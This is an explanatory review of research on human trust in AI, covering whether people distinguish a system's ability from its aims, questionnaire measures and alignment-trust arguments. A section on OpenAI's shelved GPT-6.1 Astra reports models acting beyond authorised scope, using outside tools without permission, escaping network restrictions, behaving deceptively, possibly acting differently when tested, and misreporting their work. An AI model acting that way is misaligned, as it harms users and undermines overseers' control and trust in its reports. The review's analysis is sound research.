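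Even the original result is weak evidence about perceived intent. The students rated how well 21 adjectives described the session, including "competent" and "useful" as well as "friendly" and "warm", and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. A higher score could mean that students thought the computer was kinder or better at teaching, or that they were only being polite. Belief in a computer's motives is not part of the theory either. People can thank a cash machine without thinking it is pleased, and Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that anthropomorphism, the belief that a thing has human qualities, could not explain their results.

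The replication also matters for Lee and See, who start from the premise that people respond to technology socially and conclude that trust influences reliance. Their conclusion doesn't need the premise, because the pasteurisation experiments showed directly that operators' trust in a pump was related to how they used it. But the premise was a reason for applying ideas about people, such as benevolence, to machines, and doing so now has less support.

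Researchers disagree about how far the doubts extend beyond desktop computers. *One size fits all?* reports that people behaved less considerately towards robots than towards humans in a psychological task that measures consideration for others. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that social responses will persist with chatbots, because chatbots are still an emerging technology and send stronger social signals than desktop computers. If novelty is the cause, the responses should fade as people get used to chatbots.

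*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a further possibility, that people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. For example, a regular user might come to expect a chatbot to be agreeable without taking this as a sign of affection.

### Sabotage and other faults

Someone who reacts socially to a machine may still be thinking of a person. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked whether people who apply social rules to a computer are responding to the computer or to an unseen programmer. The answer may depend on where the machine seems to be. According to the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud services judged the service provider instead of the machine in front of them. Most chatbots run on a company's servers, so their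 users may also judge the company.

Experiments could help by varying a machine's apparent motive, but this is hard to do with a machine like a pump. Researchers have instead varied the explanation for a failure. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) is a conference paper on this, and Bisantz and Seong published a journal article with the same title in 2001. The research concerned military decisions, where an enemy may tamper with the information a computer gives its operator. The researchers attributed the computer's failures to sabotage, to a hardware or software fault, or to no particular cause. The results gave some support to the idea that the cause of a failure affects how much people trust and use the aid.

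The cause of a failure is evidence about a machine's future results, though it should make no difference to people who judge the machine only by its past results. A worn part fails at random, while a saboteur will probably choose the moment when failure does most harm. An operator who cares only about performance would therefore have reason to react differently to the two, as would a customer who knew that the slanted program's mistakes were the expensive ones.

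Sabotage doesn't support this view either, because the intent to harm is the saboteur's, not the computer's. People can stop using a sabotaged computer without thinking it means harm, just as Baier's shoppers had no complaint against the food.

In a later military simulation (Fields, 2001), participants who thought they were under such an attack behaved no less trustingly than others. But many said they had been too busy to check the information or had forgotten that they could, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they thought of the system.

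### Warmth and benevolence

Changing how humanlike a machine seems comes closer to changing its apparent motives. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite two experiments of this kind in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*. De Visser and colleagues (2016) found that a humanlike design may make trust more resistant to a fall in reliability. Krämer and colleagues (2025) found that varying a social cue in an AI system's interface affected perceived benevolence without a corresponding change in perceived ability or integrity. This second result is fairly direct evidence that a machine's manner can influence what people say about its intent.

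Psychologists who study first impressions often describe them in terms of warmth and competence. Competence is much the same as ability. Warmth is how friendly and well-meaning someone seems. There are good reasons to distinguish warmth from benevolence, though the two are easily confused. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* lists warmth and benevolence separately among the qualities by which students judge conversational systems.

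Warmth is largely a manner that a person can show to everyone, whereas benevolence is directed at a particular trustor. A friendly salesman may still sell his customer the policy that pays him the most, and a curt doctor may stay late to find out what is wrong with her patient. People also tend to count sincerity as part of warmth, although it belongs under integrity.

Machines make the difference larger, because a maker can change a program's manner without changing anything else. If the slanted program greeted customers by name and asked after their families, they would probably rate it warmer, but it would still rank policies by commission. A consumer charity's program might print a bare list of policies and seem cold. Customers who judged the programs' intentions by their warmth would choose the wrong one.

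### An AI assistant on Reddit

Mao and colleagues separately measured an AI assistant's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, and how far people saw it as a person. In July 2026 they recruited Reddit users in the United States, and analysed the answers of 270. Participants installed a browser extension that they thought they were testing for a new product. It showed them a Reddit discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an "AI Assistant" panel beside it. The researchers had generated the panel's text with an AI model and checked it beforehand, so participants in the same condition saw the same words.

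In a two-by-two design, the researchers independently varied two features of the assistant. It displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. It also either gave a brief reason for its output, under the heading "Why this analysis", or gave none. A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations, and participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

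Most people noticed what the researchers had changed. About 90% correctly reported whether the assistant had one function or several, and 83% whether it had explained itself. The only reliable effect of either feature was that people who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Three functions also seemed to make the assistant look slightly more intelligent, and the explanation seemed to make it look more benevolent, but neither effect remained significant after correction for the 12 tests Mao and colleagues ran. With that many tests, one result will quite often look significant by chance.

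The possible effect of the explanation on benevolence deserves a larger study. It is just under 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the effect that a Chinese label had on human-like trust in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If the effect is real, an assistant that gives its reasons seems more concerned for the user. The explanation had almost no effect on perceived intelligence.

The other findings are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. Mao and colleagues estimated how closely perceived intelligence and anthropomorphism were each related to the three factors, holding the other constant. The relationships are expressed in standard deviations.

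| Rating of the assistant | Average (1 to 7) | Relationship with perceived intelligence | Relationship with anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.651 | 0.015 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.493 | 0.071 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.364 | 0.335 |

Among participants who saw the assistant as equally personlike, those who thought it one standard deviation more intelligent rated its ability 0.651 standard deviations higher on average, or roughly 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Perceived intelligence was related to all three factors, most strongly to ability and least to benevolence. Anthropomorphism was also related to benevolence, but its links with ability and integrity were too small to distinguish from zero.

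The view would predict this pattern. If people who see an assistant as more like a person also see it as having motives, their ratings should differ from other people's mainly on whose interests it serves. The link between anthropomorphism and benevolence was also about as strong for participants who scored high on a 17-question test of AI knowledge as for those who scored low, though most scored well.

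However, the panel was equally humanlike in every condition, so the relationship comes entirely from differences between participants. Someone who likes AI may rate the assistant highly on everything, and someone who thinks it is on her side may start to see it as a person for that reason. Krämer and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that humanlike features cause higher ratings of benevolence, because they varied such a feature.

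Some of the relationships also reflect overlapping questions. Participants rated intelligence partly on scales from "incompetent" to "competent", which is almost a question about ability, and from "irresponsible" to "responsible", which is close to integrity. The four statements about anthropomorphism included "The AI assistant has its own intentions." Anyone who agreed with that had already accepted much of what is implied by saying that it "has my best interests in mind".

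Participants saw the assistant once and couldn't ask it anything. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, they might see it less as a person as they used it more, and it would be useful to know whether their ratings of its benevolence would fall too.

### Whether the ratings express a belief

Someone who agrees that an assistant has her best interests in mind may believe that it has a mind, or she may be speaking figuratively, as a chess player does when she says that her computer wants to trap her queen. The difference matters because a customer who believes in a program's good intentions might keep trusting it after learning about the commission, while one who was speaking figuratively would lack that reason to trust it.

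Mao and colleagues' averages suggest that many participants were speaking loosely. Benevolence averaged 4.14 out of 7, but anthropomorphism averaged only 2.61, well below the midpoint of 4. Many people who would not call the assistant a person therefore still gave it a moderate score for having their interests in mind. Some may have meant that its makers designed it to help, which would be a judgement of the makers. The other two benevolence statements are easy to read this way, since an assistant can be "attentive to what would be helpful for me" just by summarising the right things.

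But the comparison is not conclusive. A score near 4 may mean that people had no opinion, in which case it isn't evidence that they thought the assistant was benevolent in any sense. The anthropomorphism score combines responses to four statements, and someone could deny that the assistant feels like a person but still believe that it has intentions. Even with an average of 2.61, a minority could have firmly believed that the assistant had a mind.

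The main evidence that people really believe a machine has intentions is that those who saw the assistant as a person agreed more that it "has my best interests in mind." If that phrase were just an idiom, it's not obvious why they would agree with it more. But a taste for figurative language could also explain the finding, because someone who readily says that a program "has its own personality" may also readily say that it cares about her.

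However, Mao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wood and colleagues in which training in how AI works changed the humanlike terms people used for it, but not how humanlike they said it was or how much they trusted it. The ratings evidently measured something other than habits of speech. They might have measured a belief, or the kind of automatic reaction that Reeves and Nass described, which people can have even when they know the machine isn't human.

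Ratings of benevolence may also reflect the rater more than the machine. In *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn had 126 students choose a route for a military convoy after watching a 30-second video of a human intelligence officer and consulting an automated map. The students then rated the officer's benevolence, although they had almost nothing to judge it by. Those who were more trusting in general gave him higher ratings, and this tendency was somewhat stronger for benevolence than for ability. People who have seen an AI assistant beside a single Reddit post have similarly little to go on. The students did not rate the map's benevolence, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rated a machine as highly.

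Some behavioural evidence suggests that people don't believe machines have intentions. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' pump experiment, people's worry about seeming untrustworthy affected how much they delegated to a supposed human partner, but not how much they delegated to an automatic controller. They apparently didn't think the controller had an opinion of them. However, it was a simple machine that never spoke, and people may treat a chatbot differently.

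A better test would make the machine's apparent aims conflict with its maker's. Suppose researchers told some customers that an insurance program had learned by itself to favour expensive policies, and that its maker took no commission and was trying to stop it. If these customers rated the program as less benevolent but thought as well of its maker as before, their ratings would be hard to explain as disguised judgements of the maker. The researchers would also have to ask the customers what they thought the program was trying to do, since some might see only a fault in its training.

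## The view that advanced AI must be trusted for its aims as well as its competence

If a program learned to favour expensive policies against its maker's wishes, its customers would lose money even if the maker was honest, and whether or not the program had a mind. They would need to ask what the program tends to pursue, as well as how well it does its job and who made it.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, defend this view for AI assistants, which take instructions in ordinary language and then plan and carry out a series of actions for the user. They ask when trust is justified, which surveys of users' beliefs can't settle. All six researchers worked at Google, which makes such assistants.

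### Two kinds of trust and two trustees

Competence trust is trust that an AI assistant has the skills it needs. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives towards the user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues introduced both terms in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), but applied competence trust only to the assistant. By "developers" they mainly mean organisations, because users can seldom judge the individual people who build a system. In a separate work, Manzini and colleagues also ask about the developers' competence, which makes four combinations, since each kind of trust can apply to the assistant or to its developers. The table gives an example of how each kind of trust can go wrong, based on cases in the two works.

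| | Competence trust | Alignment trust |
|---|---|---|
| In the assistant | A user lets an assistant manage her money, though she knows too little about finance to challenge its advice. | A patient expects a medical assistant to be as committed to her health as a doctor, but it learned its advice from laypeople on Reddit. |
| In its developers | A user assumes that a company knows how to build a safe assistant for people who need help to live independently. | A user thinks her assistant books holidays to suit her, but the company designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. |

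Manzini and colleagues hold that an AI assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. This requires developers who know how to build a capable assistant and have the "competence, motives and commitments" to build an aligned one.

Even alignment therefore takes skill as well as good motives. The honest maker whose program learned to favour expensive policies has the right motives but lacks the skill to give the program the right aims. A customer who asked only whether the maker was honest would be reassured and still lose money.

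It is less clear that developers need good motives. A company might build a well-aligned assistant only because it expects satisfied users to stay, an incentive that Manzini and colleagues acknowledge. But incentives can change, and the company can then change the assistant with an update. Gabriel and colleagues add that developers may hold sensitive information about their users. A company could misuse this information no matter how well its assistant behaved.

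"Justified" can mean that a trustee deserves trust, or that the trustor has good reasons to think so. A customer who reads a convincing but forged audit of the slanted program has good reasons to trust it, although it doesn't deserve her trust. Manzini and colleagues ultimately care whether the trustee deserves trust, but they frame their account around reasons because users can judge only from evidence. On their account, good reasons make trusting an assistant reasonable but not obligatory.

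The paper explains in a footnote that alignment covers both integrity and benevolence from Mayer's model. But like Lee and See, it counts aligned motivations as benevolence, so an assistant can be aligned without caring about anyone.

The medical assistant is an awkward example of misplaced alignment trust. Its advice is unsafe because it learned from people who didn't know medicine, which sounds like a lack of competence. Manzini and colleagues count the assistant as misaligned because its advice departs from what its developers wanted. By that standard, nearly every serious malfunction is misalignment, including the insurance program's random mistakes, which its maker didn't want either.

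Users can also trust an assistant too little. Someone who tried an old version may underestimate what it can do after an update, including things she would not want it to do, such as making a payment or imitating her voice on the phone. Manzini and colleagues also worry that distrust of well-aligned assistants would be uneven. If it were concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technology had harmed, those groups would miss out on any benefits assistants brought.

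### Why an assistant is not like a pump

Manzini and colleagues argue that assistants differ from earlier automation in ways that make their aims matter more.

One difference is that the user leaves much of the task open. She might ask an assistant to organise a birthday party, and it would choose the steps itself, perhaps using her bank account to pay for the venue. If it can't carry out even one step safely, it may cause an accident. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

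An AI assistant can carry out every step well and still do the wrong thing because it misinterpreted the instruction. Unlike setting a pump to 100 litres a minute, telling an assistant to "organise a party" leaves open how much to spend, whom to invite and which of the user's other plans to cancel. The more of these decisions the assistant makes itself, the more the result depends on what it tends to favour.

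Conversation makes it harder for users to notice that an assistant fits their aims poorly. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and answers warmly may come to seem like a friend, and people form emotional bonds with such systems even when they know they are talking to a machine. Gabriel and colleagues cite a review of research on trust in AI that found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with use, while trust in AI without a physical body starts high and falls. They also report that socially responsive behaviour can make up for low reliability. Designers could therefore increase alignment trust by making an assistant friendlier, without improving its alignment. Manzini and colleagues note that developers have a commercial reason to make assistants as appealing as they can.

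Developers' interests can also conflict with users' more directly, as when a company takes payment to favour certain hotels. Gabriel and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where doctors and patients largely share the goal of health and doctors work under a long tradition of professional standards. AI developers have no comparable tradition, and users usually don't know what a company designed its assistant to optimise. A traveller who gets a decent hotel has no reason to suspect that a better one was available for less.

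In 2024, Manzini and colleagues called their approach "anticipatory and speculative", because highly capable assistants did not yet exist. Companies now sell systems for the kind of errand Manzini's group imagined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, includes demonstrations of the model hunting for an apartment, looking for a paediatrician and filling in a US tax form.

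### Trusting as a process

John Lee has revised the approach of his 2004 review with See. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021) write that the older model didn't allow for automation becoming more capable and organisations becoming less hierarchical. They argue that research on calibration neglects both the relationship between people and capable machines and results that depend on the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience.

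Their alternative treats trusting as a process between parties who may want different things. They analyse it in terms of the decision situation, semiotics (the signs the parties give each other), the sequence of interactions, and strategy. The designer's goal becomes supporting this process through "responsivity", roughly how well the automation adjusts to the person and the circumstances, rather than maximising or even calibrating trust.

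An insurance assistant can illustrate what these terms might mean. The decision situation is that the customer wants cheap, adequate cover, while the company earns more from expensive policies. The assistant finds a cheap policy and tells her that she would have to pay the first 1,000 of any claim, which is a sign of what it is about to choose. She says she couldn't afford that, and it searches again. After several such exchanges, she settles on a strategy of letting it renew her car insurance without consulting her, but not her home insurance.

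This changes what it means to trust a machine appropriately. In Lee and See's graph, a program has a certain capability, and the user's trust should match it. But suppose the assistant gives 75 good recommendations in 100 when it acts on the customer's first request, and 90 when it asks about anything unclear and she answers carefully. Her trust then has no single number to match, because the result depends partly on her answers. A designer could help her more by improving the assistant's questions than by displaying its average success rate.

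Chiou and Lee's approach also suits tasks that involve several people. Manzini and colleagues imagine assistants choosing a restaurant for a group whose members like different food. Everyone would do best if the assistants cooperated, but each user could gain if her assistant alone held out for her favourite. The group could therefore end up with a poor choice even if every user's trust in her own assistant were perfectly calibrated.

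However, an assistant can be responsive without acting in the user's interest. The slanted program might learn when each customer gets tired of comparing policies and recommend an expensive one at that moment, adjusting closely to the customer but for its maker's benefit. Responsivity therefore can't replace alignment, and it helps users only if the assistant adjusts in order to serve their goals. The framework also comes from a review of earlier research, so it is a proposal about what to study and design for. The review did not test whether responsive machines lead to better results.

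### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had become better at its work but worse at keeping to its users' limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests showed that it had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it sometimes continued without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

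Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

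Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A measure of competence could miss the harm a model does by exceeding that scope. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an old assistant finishes 70 of 100 tasks and gives up on the rest, while a new one finishes 90 but oversteps its permission in 5 of them. If each finished task is worth 20 points to the user and each overstep loses her 150, the old assistant is worth 1,400 points and the new one 1,050, but anyone who counted only finished tasks would choose the new one.

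All this could be a problem of competence, since working out what a user has authorised is a skill. That explains the model's inaccurate reports less well, because a model that can do complicated work should usually be able to list what it did. But the public evidence is mostly what OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, and the press coverage gives no figures for how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped.

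Test results conflict on whether its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better behaved than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their intended scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations in which a model could attack software suppliers without permission. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these simulations, and AISI noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

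OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent was a different model from the one whose release was paused. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

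The new model seems to be only a partial repair. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model and quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra back. OpenAI presumably judged that the fault was now mild enough for release, but users cannot check what threshold it applied. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before the stock market debut of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait.

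Some of OpenAI's advice on using GPT-6.2 Astra resembles Chiou and Lee's idea of responsivity. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI tells developers that the model may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, it suggests telling the model to proceed on reasonable assumptions that the user can reverse, state them, and check before doing anything destructive. An insurance assistant with these instructions could compare policies overnight but would have to ask before cancelling the customer's existing one.

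### Whether a machine can have aims

Some philosophers would say that an assistant can't have good or bad aims because it has no mind. In *Keep Trusting*, Zanotti and colleagues quote Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group whose guidelines Ryan criticised. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If he is right, the table's cell for alignment trust in the assistant should be empty, and its examples belong under competence or under the developers.

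Gabriel and colleagues are open to this objection because they define alignment trust as trust that an assistant or its developers have "the right motives and commitments". Manzini and colleagues are more careful. They accept that AI systems lack motives and can't truly betray anyone, and their conditions require motives only of the developers. They also define an assistant's agency as the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a user's goal without instructions for each one, a definition that doesn't mention intentions.

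*Caveat usor* (2023) offers a compromise in which some forms of trust require a trustee with feelings or motives, but a person can also trust something by no longer questioning whether it is doing its job. A customer trusts an assistant in this way when she lets it renew her insurance and doesn't read the policy herself. But she may have stopped questioning its skill, its aims or both, so this account still needs a way to say what an assistant's aims are.

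A defender of alignment trust can answer that an aim, in the sense that matters to a user, is a stable tendency to pursue some outcomes over others. If insurers change their commission rates overnight, the slanted program starts recommending whichever policies now pay the most. If an insurer withdraws the policy with the highest commission, the program switches to the one with the next highest. It pursues commission in the sense that it keeps favoring high-commission policies when circumstances change. The erratic program's mistakes follow no such pattern. A customer can use this difference to predict which program will cost her more, without deciding whether either has a mind.

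This reading also resolves the hard case of the medical assistant. If it repeats whatever people on Reddit usually say, and its errors don't consistently lead towards any particular outcome, it lacks competence. If it kept steering patients towards one company's pills even after its developers corrected its medical knowledge, it would have a bad aim as well.

Critics may object that the definition is too broad, since a thermostat also has a stable tendency to pursue one temperature over others. A defender can accept that a thermostat has an aim in this thin sense. There is little reason to ask about that aim, because the owner sets it and the device has only one way to pursue it. Asking about a system's aims becomes important when it can choose among many means, some of which the user would forbid. Attributing aims in this sense doesn't excuse the people who built or released the system,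 since the tendency itself can't be blamed.

It is unclear whether the tendencies of current models are stable enough to count as aims. GPT-6 Astra never left its authorised scope in OpenAI's test but often did in AISI's. It may have a tendency to respect limits when a task is impossible, and a weaker one when an attack on a supplier would help. AISI also found that it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for example because the action seemed harmless. If its tendencies vary this much, "the model's aims" is shorthand for a list of tendencies, each tied to certain circumstances. Trust in them would have to be as specific as trust in a program that is good at car insurance and bad at travel insurance. A user who had seen the model respect her limits on one kind of task would have little reason to assume that it would do so on another.

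## Whether people can tell ability and intent apart

Someone may trust an assistant to book flights competently but doubt whether it acts in their interest. Most theories of trust assume that people can make these two judgments separately. But people may have only a general impression of a machine, good or bad, and use it to answer any question a researcher asks. Questions about ability and benevolence would then both measure that general impression.

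Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them, and adds that nobody had yet validated one for AI.

### What separate judgements would look like

Suppose 100 customers rate how competent, skilled, honest and principled an insurance program seems. The correlation between two sets of ratings is 0 if one doesn't help to predict the other and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. If "competent" and "skilled" correlate at 0.81, and so do "honest" and "principled", but words from different pairs correlate at only 0.41, the customers probably have two underlying opinions. Factor analysis uses the correlations between ratings to find such opinions, which researchers call factors. Exploratory factor analysis groups the ratings based on their correlations, while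 confirmatory factor analysis checks how well groups chosen in advance by the researcher reproduce those correlations.

An item's loading is its correlation with its factor. If every item has a loading of λ and the two factors correlate at φ, items on the same factor correlate at λ² and items on different factors at λ²φ. The customers' ratings fit a λ of 0.9 and a φ of 0.5. If φ were 0.97, words from different pairs would correlate at 0.79 and words from the same pair at 0.81, so the researcher could hardly tell there were two factors.

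Items can also cluster for an uninteresting reason, such as similar wording. Evidence that something changes one judgement and not the other is more convincing. If customers who learn about the commission rate the slanted program as less honest but just as skilled, they can't be basing both ratings on one impression.

A difference in average ratings is much weaker evidence that people tell ability and intent apart. Mao and colleagues' participants rated the AI assistant on Reddit higher for ability than for benevolence, and a public poll about AI's technical skill and ethics might find a similar gap. Such a gap could arise even if everyone had a single impression of AI and took off a point for ethics because it seems odd to call a machine ethical. The two ratings would then be perfectly correlated, but their averages would differ by a point.

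### Three questionnaires

Jian and colleagues developed a widely used questionnaire in 2000 by asking people which words they associated with trust and how similar the words were. The words formed two large clusters, trust and distrust. In the questionnaire, people rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system" (both quoted in *It makes you think*, 2025).

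Chancey and colleagues started from theory in 2017, matching three groups of items from an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to Lee and See's three bases of trust. They relabelled "perceived reliability" as performance, "perceived understandability" as process and "faith" as purpose. According to *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), they first wrote their version for a device that helps its operator spot tanks. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers, quotes some of Madsen and Gregor's original items.

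The third questionnaire, the *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), has 16 words or short phrases that could describe a robot or a person, in four groups: "reliable," "capable," "ethical" and "sincere." Ullman and Malle combine the first two groups into capacity trust and the last two into moral trust, which is close to the distinction between ability and perceived intent.

| Questionnaire | Group of items | Sample item |
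|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Trust | "I can trust the system" |
| | Distrust | "The system is deceptive" |
| Chancey and colleagues (Madsen and Gregor's wording) | Performance | "I can rely on the system to function properly" |
| | Process | "I understand how the system will assist me with decisions I have to make" |
| | Purpose | Believing advice "even when I don't know for certain that it is correct" |
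| Ullman and Malle | Reliable | "predictable" |
| | Capable | "skilled" |
| | Sincere | "candid" |
| | Ethical | "principled" |

### Why two measures of trust hardly agree

Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the first two questionnaires, Jian's and Chancey's, in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024). They reanalysed ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments, where an imperfect alarm system helped the students monitor gauges while they did other tasks. The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, but Jian's distrust items predicted none of them.

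A researcher's conclusions can therefore depend on the choice of questionnaire. In one of the four experiments, students reported more trust in the alarm with three tasks than with two, but only on Jian's questionnaire. In another, a heavier workload affected trust on Chancey's questionnaire but not on Jian's.

Yamani and colleagues also found that trust and distrust were separate factors in Jian's questionnaire. This conflicts with the view of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that distrust is just a lack of trust. Scharowski and colleagues also argue, in the published 2025 version of their work, that trust and distrust are distinct.

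If trust and distrust are separate, combining their scores can be misleading. Researchers often reverse the five distrust items and average all 12, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which validates the questionnaire for AI, also uses a single average. Suppose one customer finds an insurance program dependable but underhanded, and gives 6 to each distrust item and 5 to each trust item. Another finds it honest but useless, and gives 2 to every item. After reversal, the first customer averages 3.75 and the second 3.67, so their trust scores are almost the same even though their complaints are opposite.

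Jian's two factors, trust and distrust, could reflect a distinction between ability and intent, or just the wording of the items. Distrust items such as "deceptive" and "underhanded" describe motive, but the distrust items are also the negative ones. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree with both positive and negative items, which makes trust and distrust look less like opposites. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a negative item about ability, such as "The system is clumsy", and seeing which factor it joins.

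### What the purpose items measure

Yamani and colleagues found that performance, process and purpose were distinct factors in Chancey's questionnaire. In one of the experiments they reanalysed, a heavy workload lowered the students' ratings of performance and process but not of purpose. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that people can tell ability and intent apart, though the workload did not change how the alarm behaved.

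The three factors are probably still closely related. Chancey and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.97 for the whole questionnaire, and 0.96, 0.91 and 0.93 for performance, process and purpose. Internal consistency (α) depends on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

An α of 0.97 for all 15 items implies an average correlation of 0.68 between items. If each factor has five items, the average correlation within a factor is about 0.74, so items from different factors must correlate at about 0.66. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between the factors, though rounding alone could move this estimate to about 0.8 or to nearly 1.

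The purpose items are also doubtful measures of perceived intent. Someone who doesn't know whether a program's advice is correct may still believe it because the program has been reliable so far, or because she has no time to check. Neither reason concerns why the maker built the program. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a questionnaire that also started from Lee and See's three bases. Only two of its seven original purpose items reflected the basic definition of purpose, and the other five were about faith and benevolence.

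The weak link between the two questionnaires supports this doubt. People who think a machine is deceptive should think worse of its purpose, yet distrust scores on Jian's questionnaire did not predict purpose scores on Chancey's. However, the students had little reason to suspect a simulated alarm of deceiving them. If nearly all of them gave low ratings for deception, those ratings varied too little to predict much about purpose.

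### Changing one judgement at a time

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested their questionnaire on 798 people. They used four scenarios and changed the robot's behaviour for better or worse on one of their four dimensions, which made 32 conditions with about 25 people in each. The changes affected ratings on all four dimensions, but the overall pattern best fitted two dimensions, one combining reliable and capable and the other combining ethical and sincere.

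This is some of the best evidence that people can judge a robot's ability and intent separately, because it doesn't depend only on which answers go together. For these robots, reliability went with ability, which fits Lee and See, who placed it with performance, better than Mayer and colleagues, who placed it with integrity.

The experiment shows that people can separate ability from intent when someone gives them evidence about one, but not that they do so when they must work out for themselves whether a failure was clumsy or dishonest, as a customer with one bad policy does. The questionnaire also needs more published testing. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an expert review of a 2023 paper on a later version, found no test of factor structure, reliability or validity in that paper, though it notes that much of the information is in Ullman's dissertation.

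A change that affects only intent can be quite small, like the Chinese label that lowered human-like trust in Liu and colleagues' chatbot but did not change functionality trust. The evidence on functionality is stronger than a mere failure to find an effect, because the American and Chinese groups' ratings were so close that Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more, about the size of the effect on human-like trust.

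### Whether benevolence and integrity are one judgement

Choung and colleagues' 2023 questionnaire had items for all three of Mayer's factors, but an exploratory analysis of people's answers produced only two. One was competence. The other, human-like trust, combined benevolence and integrity because the answers did not separate them.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.966 between benevolence and integrity in their own data. The benevolence factor explained about 66% of the variation in its own items on average, but shared 93% of its variation with integrity. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, a three-factor model scored 0.957 and a two-factor model scored 0.955, so the third factor barely improved the fit.

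In these results, the two parts of perceived intent merge, but ability stays separate. That is a problem for measuring all three of Mayer's factors, though it is fairly encouraging for researchers who only want to distinguish ability from intent. However, Liu and colleagues compared a two-factor model with a three-factor model and not with a one-factor model, so their best evidence that people separated ability from intent is the effect of the label.

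Mao and colleagues found that ability, benevolence and integrity were distinct factors for their AI assistant. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.62, ability and integrity at 0.67, and ability and benevolence at 0.51. Integrity was at least as close to ability as to benevolence, which makes it harder to treat perceived intent as a single judgement. One integrity item may partly explain this, because an assistant that "provides unbiased information" has to be competent enough to recognise bias and honest enough to avoid it.

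The two studies may disagree because their participants knew different things. Liu and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot before using it. They had a nationality to react to, but nothing that would lead them to rate the chatbot's benevolence and integrity differently. Mao and colleagues' participants had at least seen the assistant summarise a discussion. The studies also worded their questionnaire items differently, and two of Liu and colleagues' benevolence items were so alike that the researchers had to allow for the similarity in their analysis.

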